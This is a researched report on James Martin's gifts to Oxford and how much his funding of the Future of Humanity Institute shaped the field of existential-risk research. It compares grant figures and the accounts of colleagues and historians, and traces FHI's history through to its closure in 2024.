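# James Martin and the growth of existential-risk research

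## James Martin's career and his gifts to Oxford

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British author and computing consultant who turned to forecasting and philanthropy later in life. In 2005 he endowed the James Martin 21st Century School, a research school at the University of Oxford that became the Oxford Martin School in 2010. One of the first groups it funded was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few colleagues studied humanity's long-term prospects. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school funded FHI directly from 2005 to 2012. FHI closed in 2024.

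Much of FHI's work concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for any risk of very severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) treats nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk, because a war could kill a billion people and still leave survivors able to rebuild. The study of such dangers was not yet an established academic discipline when FHI opened (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*), but it is now. Other people might have paid for the same work, so this report assesses Martin's counterfactual influence on the field, meaning the difference he made compared with what would probably have happened without him. That influence depends partly on what he meant the money to do and how much he gave.

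### From IBM to the lecture circuit

Martin grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, Leicestershire, the only child of a clerk, and won a scholarship to read physics at Keble College, Oxford. Campbell-Kelly (2013), in *James Martin obituary*, says he arrived in 1950, while Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, says 1952. He also sat in on lectures by the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Isaiah Berlin, which Campbell-Kelly says left a permanent impression on him.

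After national service he joined IBM in 1959. The company was developing "real-time" systems, which process each transaction as it arrives instead of holding it for a later batch, and it sent Martin to New York to work on one of them, Sabre, the reservation system it was building with American Airlines. He later helped European airlines and banks adopt the technology. He told Santamaria (2010), in *The Time Is Now*, that he had spent the whole of Boxing Day 1962 with the president of IBM's international business, who had heard him say that computers communicating over telephone lines would change the world. The president wanted to know whether this was true or nonsense and, if it was true, what IBM should do about it.

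In the mid-1960s Martin moved to IBM's in-house university in New York, the Systems Research Institute, and began to write. His first textbook, on programming real-time systems, came out in 1965, and he wrote more than 60 others for the same publisher over the next twenty years. IBM did not usually let employees profit from royalties but made an exception for him. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013) credits him with 104 books and calls him the highest-selling author on computing for 25 years.

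*The Wired Society*, Martin's forecast of a world connected by computer networks, reached a general readership. Campbell-Kelly dates the book to 1977, while Williamson's *Dr James Martin* (2013) and the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* give 1978. Martin wrote it in 1977 during a year's leave from IBM, when he also ran seminars for executives. Williamson reports that the year earned him a million dollars and convinced him to work for himself. For the next quarter of a century he toured the world lecturing to business audiences, often for five days at a time. In 1981 he set up a London consultancy, James Martin Associates, which sold a method for designing large computer systems and grew into an international firm, Headstrong.

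### The Hong Kong lecture

Martin traced his change of direction to a lecture he gave to a business audience in Hong Kong the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had rewritten the lecture to address the attacks, but the first question was about an IBM operating system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79*, Martin later said this made him see that he had to move from the minutiae of technology to human survival. MoneyWeek, drawing on an article by Ian Goldin, who directed the School from 2006 to 2016, reports that it was the only question anybody asked.

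The story may be a little too neat, because Martin's worries were older than the lecture. Goldin himself noted that Martin's 1987 book *Technology's Crucible* contained a scenario of a major terrorist attack on New York. Campbell-Kelly dates Martin's growing concern about humankind, including about climate change and nuclear proliferation, to around 1990. Martin's explanation to Santamaria had no single turning point. He said he had travelled the world lecturing, had met many of the people at the top, and had begun to realise that the planet's problems were going to get worse. The Hong Kong audience probably gave him a reason to act on a concern he already had.

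Martin's career also left him frustrated with narrow specialization. According to Goldin, he thought the world was growing more complex while executives, academics and policymakers each kept to their own fields. The School he later funded was mainly meant to remedy this narrowness, and the list of dangers it would study was left fairly open.

### Setting up the School

Martin's first large commitment to Oxford was smaller. In March 2004 Times Higher Education's *Student largesse* (2004) reported that he had promised £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, which could rise to more than £1 million a year in twenty years. The institute was based in the university's business school. IFTF's *Visit to the James Martin Institute*, by a forecaster, describes a seminar audience there that included a historian of France, a sociologist and a veteran of forecasting at the oil company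 Shell.

By then Martin was already discussing a larger project with John Hood, who became Oxford's vice-chancellor in 2004. Garner traces the idea to a meeting in Bermuda, where Martin lived, about three years before the School's launch, when Hood had not yet taken up his post. Martin told Santamaria that Hood (whose name the magazine printed as "John Hewitt") stayed with him for a week while they worked out the details.

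Martin had considered American universities, including Harvard and Yale. He told Garner in 2005 that an American school would drift towards technological solutions, and that he wanted people to look at the human side as well. Five years later he told Santamaria that in America the work would have been mainly engineering, with philosophy played down, whereas Oxford had more philosophers than any other university. This preference is surprising in a man who had made his fortune from computers, and it mattered later because Bostrom's subject did not fit naturally in an engineering faculty.

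Oxford announced the gift in early June 2005. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* reported that the endowment would provide about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity, a 5% return on £60 million. In his statement, Martin spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", which is close to the language of existential risk. The topics listed beside it were much broader: climate change, ageing societies, inequality between countries, and epidemics.

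CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, from the European Union's research news service, describes how the School was to work. It had a hub, made up of a director, a small administrative staff and around ten James Martin Fellows, and separate research institutes, each with its own subject and head. Early institutes studied the mind, ageing and environmental change. The Institute for Science and Civilisation was responsible for bringing the others together. The other institutes each received three years of funding, based on a project outline with defined objectives. An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, that the School was "a virtual school in a way", with no real central base.

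Martin's money could start research that no established department would have taken on. The School had a permanent income, but its institutes had to win further support, from the School or elsewhere, if they wanted to last. The School later began calling for proposals every three years. In one round, described in the University of Oxford's *£6.4m research award to tackle 21st century challenges*, more than 330 academics applied and six projects shared £6.4 million from Martin's endowment. The judges looked for academic excellence, problems of global scale and potential impact outside universities.

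### The matched-funding challenge

In March 2009, at the height of the financial crisis, Martin offered up to $50 million more if other donors matched it. The environmental news site edie reported that each donation had to be at least $1 million and that donors had until 12 March 2010. Goldin told Garner (2009), in *Tycoon gives Oxford £36m to tackle threat of climate change*, that he had feared the crisis would put people off giving. An offer of £800,000 for research on inner-city life had already come in.

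The School met the target within the year. Newman (2010) reported in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* that thirty donors took part, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. The Oxford Martin School announced that the scheme had raised $100 million for 19 projects; half came from Martin and half from the other donors. Goldin and his colleagues chose the 19 projects from more than 35 applications. The projects ranged from vaccine design and tidal power to computational cosmology. The School relaunched under its present name that autumn, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School*.

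Existential risk was a small part of the broad school that Martin had paid for, even after its expansion. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists 29 institutes and programmes under four themes, including ten on energy and the environment, seven on health, and four on ethics and governance, one of which was FHI. Some of the others worked on dangers that could become global catastrophes, such as emerging infections, but only FHI studied humanity's whole future.

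### How much he gave

Published figures for Martin's gifts to Oxford range from £60 million to more than $150 million. They differ mostly because of exchange rates and whether they include the 2009 pledge as well as the 2005 gift.

Guinnessy, writing two months after the launch, gave the 2005 benefaction as "£60 million ($100 million)", so the two most common figures are the same gift in different currencies. In 2009, after the pound had fallen, edie converted the $100 million to £71 million, and Newman (2010), in *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, converted it to £66 million. Ough's figure of more than £70 million for the 2005 gift is therefore probably the same $100 million at the 2009 rate. Alternatively, it could include the £670,000 a year promised in 2004, which at a 5% return would need about £13 million of capital and bring the total to £73 million. Garner reported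 in 2005 that the School would absorb the earlier institute's research, which leaves open whether the $100 million included the earlier promise or came on top of it.

Campbell-Kelly's figure of $150 million combines the $100 million Martin gave in 2005 with the $50 million he put into the challenge. Williamson lists the same two gifts in pounds, as £60 million and £30 million. Williamson and MoneyWeek both date the first gift to 2004, perhaps confusing it with the promise made that March.

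Two figures are harder to reconcile. Garner's 2009 article reports that Martin spent £100 million to set up the School, apparently with a pound sign in place of a dollar sign. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported after his death that his gifts to the university "greatly exceed £100 million". $150 million comes to £90 million at Guinnessy's rate and about £106 million at edie's, so "greatly" is hard to justify at either rate. Martin may have given more than Oxford announced, or the newspaper may have started from the mistaken £100 million. The *Los Angeles Times* also reported that he gave "more than" $150 million, which could reflect the 2004 promise, though the newspaper does not break the sum down.

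### The gift to Monterey

Outside Oxford, Martin also paid for research on catastrophe. In 2007 he made an endowed gift to a centre at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, a graduate school of Middlebury College. The centre, which took his name, uses research and training to work against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Middlebury's notice of his death does not include the amount of the gift.

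According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, William Potter established it in 1989 with a handful of students. Garner reported in 2005 that Oxford was the only institution Martin had given to by then. Campbell-Kelly is therefore wrong both that Martin founded the centre and that he did so before turning to Oxford.

The correction affects how much credit he can take. His gift to Monterey strengthened a centre that had existed for eighteen years and would presumably have carried on without him, whereas his money started the Oxford school. The Monterey gift is better evidence of what he cared about than of his impact. Weapons of mass destruction are among the clearest global catastrophic risks, and they held his attention until he died in June 2013, having just finished a book on them, *The War and Peace of the Nuclear Age*. His widow planned to put it online for free,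 according to the obituary reposted by Jenkins (2013) in *James Martin, Technology Consultant and Oxford Benefactor*.

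## What the funding records show

The Oxford Martin School supplied more than half of FHI's recorded income in its first decade, even though FHI received only a small part of what Martin gave Oxford. The fullest list of grants is in a footnote in the final report by Sandberg, who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed. He rounded the sums, so FHI's early reports and its funders' announcements are useful for checking them.

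### Grants up to 2016

The School funded Bostrom's group in two rounds. The first was a multi-year grant to FHI, which the School extended several times. The second went to the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech), which began in 2011 under Bostrom's direction. The other large funder was Amlin, a reinsurer, or insurer of insurance companies. Amlin wanted to know whether the industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models could itself cause a crisis like that of 2007–8.

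| Funder | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running FHI |
| The School, through FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its effects |
| A private donor | Alongside the FutureTech grant | £225,000 | Supplement to FutureTech |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
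| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations to FHI |

The two School grants total £2.5 million, about 57% of the £4.4 million in the table. Sandberg puts the School's share at 60%, with 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. He may have counted the £225,000 as part of the £760,000 from individuals, which would reduce the total to about £4.2 million and raise the School's share to about 60%.

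FHI's £2.5 million was under 4% of Martin's £70 million benefaction, but the endowment's income is a slightly fairer comparison because the School planned to spend only that. At £3 million a year, the income would have totalled £27 million from 2006 to 2014, and FHI received the equivalent of about 9% of it. That is close to an equal share for one of the dozen or so institutes the School had before it expanded in 2010, so the School seems to have funded FHI much like its other institutes.

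### Checking the 60% figure

Sandberg's breakdown leaves out public research grants. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which studied the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008. FHI shared the project with another Oxford group, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Sandberg gives no figure for the funding.

He also seems to have left out two awards from 2015, although his percentages cover 2005 to 2016. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave FHI researchers $1.8 million, and the European Research Council gave €2 million. FHI probably spent most of this money after 2016, which would be a good reason to exclude it. Counting both awards in full would add roughly £2.6 million and reduce the School's share to a little over a third. The 60% is a fair figure for the years before the 2015 awards,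 but not for everything FHI had won by 2016.

The School's share also varied from year to year. David Althaus quoted FHI's annual report for the year to September 2009 in a comment on Kaj_Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011), a post on the web forum LessWrong. That year, the School provided about half of FHI's budget and "a few visionary philanthropists" provided the rest. The donations in the report total about £231,000, including £161,308 from one anonymous donor. If the School gave about the same amount, FHI had roughly £460,000 that year.

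FHI's first two annual budgets were much smaller, at £203,665 and £263,113. The School's first grant averaged a little under £190,000 a year, so it probably covered most of FHI's early costs, when other money would have been hardest to get. Academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and Sandberg says FHI started with none of these. Althaus noticed that FHI appeared to have spent only £135,815 of its second budget, which would suggest that money was not the main constraint. But he suspected he was misreading the tables, and Sandberg remembers FHI being short of money in those years.

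After the matched-funding challenge, some of the James Martin 21st Century School's money came from donors other than Martin. But that money was for the 19 chosen projects, and the School's newsletter announcing them listed FHI only as an existing institute and did not list FutureTech. FutureTech's £1.2 million may well have come from Martin's original endowment, with the private donor's £225,000 on top.

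The Oxford Martin School says its funding ended in 2012, but Sandberg's list shows School money reaching the institute until 2014. The School probably counts FHI and FutureTech as separate programmes, in which case its 2012 date applies only to the first grant. Sandberg counts both, which makes sense because Bostrom directed both and they shared a building.

The Oxford Martin School has not been consistent about this either. Its publication *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives 2015 as the end of the second grant, and its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives the same year as the end of the School's funding for FHI itself. The remaining one-year difference may only mean that the programme spent its last money late.

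### The larger grants that followed

FHI's income rose sharply after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, in 2014. The Future of Life Institute made its awards in July 2015, through a programme that Elon Musk had funded. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* reports that nearly 300 applicants competed for almost $7 million. The largest grant went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. The European grant funded research on making decisions under radical uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions is little help.

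Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, then became FHI's most important funder. It recommended a grant of £1.6 million in March 2017, when FHI was spending about £1 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), £1 million of the grant was for reserves, so that FHI could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about its next grant. The rest was for junior staff.

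The 2018 award was much larger, at up to £13.3 million. The School's announcement listed £6 million as committed up front, with further money for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's page on the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a slightly higher maximum of £13.4 million over three years. By January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million, with the remainder conditional on successful hiring.

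The School's whole £2.5 million is less than a fifth of the maximum value of the 2018 award. But FHI never spent a large part of that award, which Sandberg blames on the Faculty of Philosophy's limited capacity to handle hiring and its hiring freezes. A few hundred thousand pounds had mattered more ten years earlier, when FHI might have had no researchers without it.

### What the School paid for directly

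The School's first grant mainly paid for salaries. FHI began with a director and three salaried researchers. The early recruits listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* include Sandberg and Rebecca Roache, who worked on human enhancement, and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who worked on decisions under risk. Althaus used FHI's budget tables to put Bostrom's salary at about £50,000 and a James Martin research fellow's at about £45,000. He estimated total salaries at roughly £180,000 a year, close to the average value of the School's grant.

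Between November 2005 and July 2007, this small group produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Not all of this work was about humanity's future. Bostrom complained that a shortage of unrestricted money forced FHI to seek academic grants and take on less relevant work to win them. Some hires were also an odd fit. Eric Mandelbaum, a paid researcher at FHI in 2010–11, worked mainly on the philosophy of mind, and his papers included one on John Locke's answer to an old thought experiment.

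In these years the group contributed to existential-risk research mainly by bringing together people who had been working separately. In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on threats ranging from asteroids to nuclear war, and FHI held a conference on the same subject. The University of Oxford's podcast listings include several of the talks. Robin Hanson, an economist, spoke about how the severity of many kinds of disaster follows a power law, meaning that small events are common and a few enormous ones cause much of the harm. Toby Ord, a philosopher, discussed whether a new particle accelerator could destroy the world.

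Ord's talk drew on his work with Hillerbrand and Sandberg. The three argued that when a safety study puts a disaster's probability at, say, one in a billion, the chance that the study contains a mistake is probably far greater. The low estimate is not very reassuring, because most of the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the calculation is wrong. The argument applies to existential risks generally, since nobody can estimate them from a record of past cases.

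Martin's other Oxford institute, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, also helped: one of its programmes organised a meeting at the School in July 2008. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), which FHI published as a technical report, documents the meeting.

FHI's other early attempt to start a field was in brain emulation, the idea of copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap of the technology this would require, based on a two-day workshop in May 2007. The subject has stayed small, though many of the workshop's participants met again in Oxford in 2023 to review progress.

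FutureTech paid for a second set of people and was worth about £400,000 a year, roughly twice the annual value of the School's first grant. Its project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later helped set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The programme also brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, and Sandberg gives him much of the credit for FHI's conferences on AI.

One of its posts was for research on the social and economic effects of new technology. The post, advertised as the *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, was for one year full-time or two years part-time, and was open to economists. The advertisement does not name the person appointed, but the post closely matches the work of Carl Frey, an economist who joined the group around then. In 2013 Frey and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department, estimated that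 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation. They had estimated which jobs machines might become able to do, but newspapers often treated the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

### What the grants made possible

The School is also linked to FHI's work on AI safety, but less directly. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on the subject, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In January 2012, Sandberg forwarded an advertisement to a mailing list for a three-year fellowship on machine superintelligence within FutureTech (Sandberg 2012, *Oxford*). The fellowship was named after Alexander Tamas, presumably its donor. The timing is consistent with Dewey taking this fellowship. If he did, private money paid for one of the two hires, and the School provided the programme he joined.

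The School lists *Superintelligence* among FutureTech's results, but Bostrom had started it in 2009 as a general book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, and FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, before FutureTech began, so the second grant did not start the project. School money still supported Bostrom and the colleagues who discussed his drafts through most of the five years he spent on the book, at an institute where he did not have to teach. He might have written some version of it in an ordinary philosophy post, but probably more slowly and with fewer colleagues to discuss it with.

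FHI's influence also depended on people it did not pay. Its research associates were unsalaried, including Ćirković, who co-edited the 2008 book, and Hanson, who was paid by an American university. An Oxford college paid Ord in the early years. The School's grants gave these people an institute to belong to and somewhere to meet. This was useful, though a smaller contribution than employing them.

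Later donors' money is even less directly connected to Martin, although the School's grants helped to attract it. In explaining its 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy called *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output so far. It also worried that extra money would have diminishing returns, because much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose time was already paid for. This makes the early grants look like better value than their size suggests, since they supported Bostrom before he had a bestseller or a large institute.

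The School continued Frey and Osborne's research on jobs in its Programme on Technology and Employment, later the Programme on the Future of Work, while FHI increasingly relied on other funders for its work on superintelligence.

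## What colleagues and historians say about his role beside Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees

People who knew FHI from the inside give Martin more credit than the size of its grants would suggest. Sandberg writes that his role "cannot be overstated". Martin provided FHI's first funding, argued for it on his visits to Oxford, and took a special interest in its research. He saw this as a "make or break century" of interconnected problems, a view that suited FHI's interdisciplinary work. *James Martin's death* (2013), a LessWrong tribute by someone who had met him a couple of times, says that "Without him, there would have been no FHI."

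These accounts come from people sympathetic to Martin. Martin's money partly funded Sandberg's job, and Sandberg admits that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He also did not see how FHI won its funding, because Oxford interviewed him in July 2005, a month after it announced Martin's gift. His memory of Martin's advocacy is better evidence, since he was there for Martin's later visits, but he does not say whom Martin spoke to or what came of it.

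Martin's enthusiasm probably helped FHI keep the School's support, but according to Sandberg, the School also relied on FHI to look out for long-term, overarching problems while the other institutes worked on more specific ones.

### How Bostrom reached Martin

The journalist Tom Ough gives the fullest account of FHI's origin in his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Ough writes that Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped the plan could include his own subjects and made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

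According to a story passed down by FHI's staff, Oxford liked to seat its donors next to exciting academics at dinner, and one evening it put Bostrom beside Martin. Bostrom talked about existential risk and about transhumanism, the view that technology should be used to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. One FHI veteran told Ough that Martin was "blown away".

Ough warns that this anecdote is second-hand. Martin is dead, and Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Later in the chapter, however, Ough states as fact that the two men sat together at dinner. They probably did dine together, perhaps more than once, but nobody has shown that a dinner decided anything. The approach to the development office is more believable, and it means that Bostrom went looking for the money and Martin did not pick him out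 unprompted.

Martin explained to interviewers why he chose Oxford, but he seems to have left no detailed account of why Bostrom's group should be part of the School. The best sign of his interest is a documentary featuring Bostrom that he produced in 2006, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of the chapter. FHI had already opened by then, so the film is evidence that Martin liked what he had funded, but it doesn't show how he came to fund it.

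Ough relies heavily on former staff, who seem content with the result. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) memorial website links to both of Ough's accounts, and Bostrom's own site reproduces the chapter. Ough quotes critics, but mostly on how Bostrom ran FHI and on the quality of its work, and nobody in either account disputes Martin's role.

Some admirers gave Martin credit that belonged to Bostrom. In October 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation gave Martin its annual prize for warning of future dangers, citing the achievements of "his Future of Humanity Institute". *Lifeboat Foundation names James Martin 2007 Guardian Award Winner* (KurzweilAI, 2007) lists FHI among the institutions he founded. Martin had founded the Oxford Martin School, but Bostrom named FHI, chose its researchers and set its agenda. The Oxford Martin School says only that FHI began with the School's funding.

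### What each man supplied

Bostrom had supplied the central idea before Martin's gift. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, date its beginning to his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". Earlier authors had mostly written about particular dangers, or about extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom treated all existential risks as one subject, including those that people would survive. He sorted them into four kinds:

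- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never develop into something greater.
- In a "shriek", it does develop, but into only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly loses nearly everything worth valuing.

The paper also proposed a rule that anyone trying to help humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding all four. Researchers could take each possible cause of disaster, trace the steps from cause to catastrophe, and look for a place to interrupt them. Bostrom then spent nineteen years running an institute that did this.

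Martin Rees, a celebrated cosmologist who had been Astronomer Royal since 1995, brought scientific standing, which presumably made his warnings harder to dismiss than the same warnings from a young transhumanist. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he surveyed threats from biological weapons, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres consider that estimate of little scientific value but say it drew both the public and scholars to the subject.

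Martin gave FHI money and a home inside a university, and spoke in its favour as the School's founder. The home was valuable in itself. Collapse's *Existential Risk (Interview)*, an early conversation with Bostrom, opens with the remark that it was surprising for Britain's most traditionalist university to host such an institute. The School also put FHI in touch with researchers in other fields. Its director, Ian Goldin, expected every institute to be able to answer the question "so what?", and the School was willing to support work with policymakers around the world if the answer was good.

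The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics also hosted FHI, which developed inside and alongside it and shared offices with it for years. Bostrom already had his post at Oxford, so Martin's money mattered mainly because it let Bostrom hire other people.

### From Oxford to Cambridge

Rees's part in building institutions came later, when he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which started at Cambridge in 2012. CSER's link to Martin is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the School-funded FutureTech programme at FHI. Sandberg calls Ó hÉigeartaigh "instrumental in making it real" and says he became CSER's founding executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh apparently did some of this work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge.

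Martin's money helped to employ one of the people who built CSER, and FHI showed that a university could house such a centre. But calling CSER his creation too would overstate his role. Rees had published his warning two years before Martin's gift, and Beard and Torres credit CSER's founding partly to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

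CSER also developed its own way of studying catastrophic risks. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and four colleagues proposed classifying global catastrophes by which vital system fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people do not stop it. The food supply is one such system. A regional famine would not threaten humanity, but dust or soot high in the atmosphere could ruin harvests everywhere, whether it came from a volcano, an asteroid or burning cities. Bostrom had instead started with a list of separate causes, and Beard and Torres treat the 2018 proposal as part of a newer approach to the field.

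### Whether the field needed him

The argument for Martin's importance rests mainly on timing. In 2005 academic funders had little reason to support a new and odd subject, and the donors who later paid for most of the work were not yet funding it. Effective altruism took shape only from about 2009, and at first focused on global poverty. Ough describes FHI as the only institute of its kind in the world when it opened. Without the School's grant, Bostrom would probably have spent those years working alone and writing some interesting papers.

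The ideas did not depend on Martin. Besides Bostrom's paper and Rees's book, the philosopher John Leslie had published *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of human extinction, in 1996. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was already working on the dangers of AI. Other money also came fairly soon, with private donors covering about half of FHI's budget by 2009. But they were giving to an institute that already had staff and publications, and they might not have paid to start one.

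The later donors are also an awkward test, because FHI helped to create them. In 2006 it helped launch *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about rationality from which LessWrong grew, and its largest grants came after *Superintelligence* had made Bostrom famous. Effective altruism would probably have existed without FHI. Arguments by the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit about helping the poor led Toby Ord to co-found the movement's first major charity, Giving What We Can. It is much less certain that the movement would have turned its attention so quickly from poverty to human extinction without Ord's colleagues at FHI.

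A reasonable guess is that Martin brought the first institute forward by several years. If FHI's early private donors or CSER's founders would have acted without his example, it might have come four to seven years later. If the large donors of 2015 and after needed *Superintelligence* to persuade them, it could have come ten or more years later. Ough takes a similar view of FHI as a whole. He thinks that without FHI, people would still have taken up AI governance and the question of whether computers might one day have feelings, but later and with fewer experts.

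Martin cannot take all the credit for those years, even if the estimate is right. He endowed a school with a very broad remit, and there is no sign that the school would have set up an institute on existential risk if Bostrom had not asked. Martin would probably have paid for one more institute on health or the environment instead. Bostrom would still have had his ideas and a job without Martin.

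Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of FHI's research was poor and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objects to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives may be driving all of them. Ough wonders whether the vivid descriptions of powerful AI in *Superintelligence* made technology executives keener to build it. Seth Baum, who runs another institute in the field, thinks some of Bostrom's ideas about AI are outdated, but that FHI backed up its fame with serious research.

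### Martin's place in the histories

At least one standard account of the field omits Martin. Beard and Torres write that Bostrom established FHI within Oxford's philosophy department in 2005, and they name neither Martin nor his School anywhere in the chapter or its notes. They do discuss funding, and say that effective altruism's most significant contribution may have been the resources it brought. They also say that the scholars who first unified the field were those who could most easily draw on the wealth and reputation of elite universities, which is a fair description of what Martin gave Bostrom.

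They probably left Martin out because they divide the field into three waves by definitions, values, classifications and methods, and he contributed to none of these. They also place themselves in the third wave, which is critical of Bostrom's approach, and Beard works at CSER, so they had no special reason to celebrate FHI's patron. The omission suggests that the field uses no concept that came from Martin, but it is little evidence of whether his money mattered.

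Other histories cover subjects in which a funder has no obvious place. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) is, according to its subtitle, a history of "the science and ethics of annihilation". Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023) follows people who tried over the past seventy-five years to understand and avert dangers such as nuclear weapons. Martin appears in histories that explain how an office in Oxford came to exist, such as Sandberg's and Ough's. He is a minor figure even in these, and Ough gives him a few paragraphs in a chapter of about thirty pages.

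### The end of FHI

Martin died a year before *Superintelligence* came out and so missed FHI's most successful period. His colleagues hung his picture in the James Martin Room, the whiteboard-lined office where they did much of their thinking together. FHI grew to around 40 staff, but its relations with the Faculty of Philosophy were deteriorating, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Staff believed the faculty was trying to throttle them.

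Part of the trouble was that the two groups valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. FHI also found the paperwork maddening. Sandberg reports that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

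FHI was at fault too. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 a racist email Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. He apologised, and the university suspended him while it investigated. That August the university told him it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work.

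Late that year, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, Oxford said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

The dispute makes Martin's advocacy look more valuable in retrospect. In its last years FHI had far more money than he ever gave it, but it no longer had a patron with his standing at Oxford. It asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the request went down badly. Martin might not have done any better, since the faculty's complaints were partly justified, but he had at least been a benefactor of the whole university.

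Much of FHI's work continued elsewhere. Its largest team had already left Oxford in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, and other former staff moved to AI companies, think tanks and government. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Several colleagues, including Ord, regrouped at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit independent of the university. At the pub gathering that staff called FHI's wake, Ord pointed out that the institute had far outlasted its initial three years of funding. He has since also started working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, according to Ough.

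## Martin's optimism about technology and the record of his forecasts

In his 2006 book *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, published the year after he endowed the School, Martin explained why he thought the future needed so much research. He wrote that this century could be humanity's last or the start of a far better civilisation, depending on decisions people would soon have to make.

Martin compared the 21st century to a river canyon with a narrow bottleneck in the middle. At the bottleneck, around 2050, the world's population would peak, water and farmland would be under the most strain, and technology would be changing rapidly. He called the young people who would have to steer humanity through it the "transition generation". He expected plentiful clean energy after the bottleneck, but also a new kind of turbulence as computers overtook human intelligence and people learned to alter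 human nature.

Martin based this picture on about a hundred trends that he thought had too much momentum to stop easily, such as population growth and the build-up of greenhouse gases. He hoped to soften their effects with "leverage factors", small and politically achievable actions with very large results. Teaching women in poor countries to read is cheap, for example, and women who can read tend to have fewer children. The biggest leverage factor he could think of was a decision by China's government to make clean cars, solar panels and wind turbines at the world's lowest cost.

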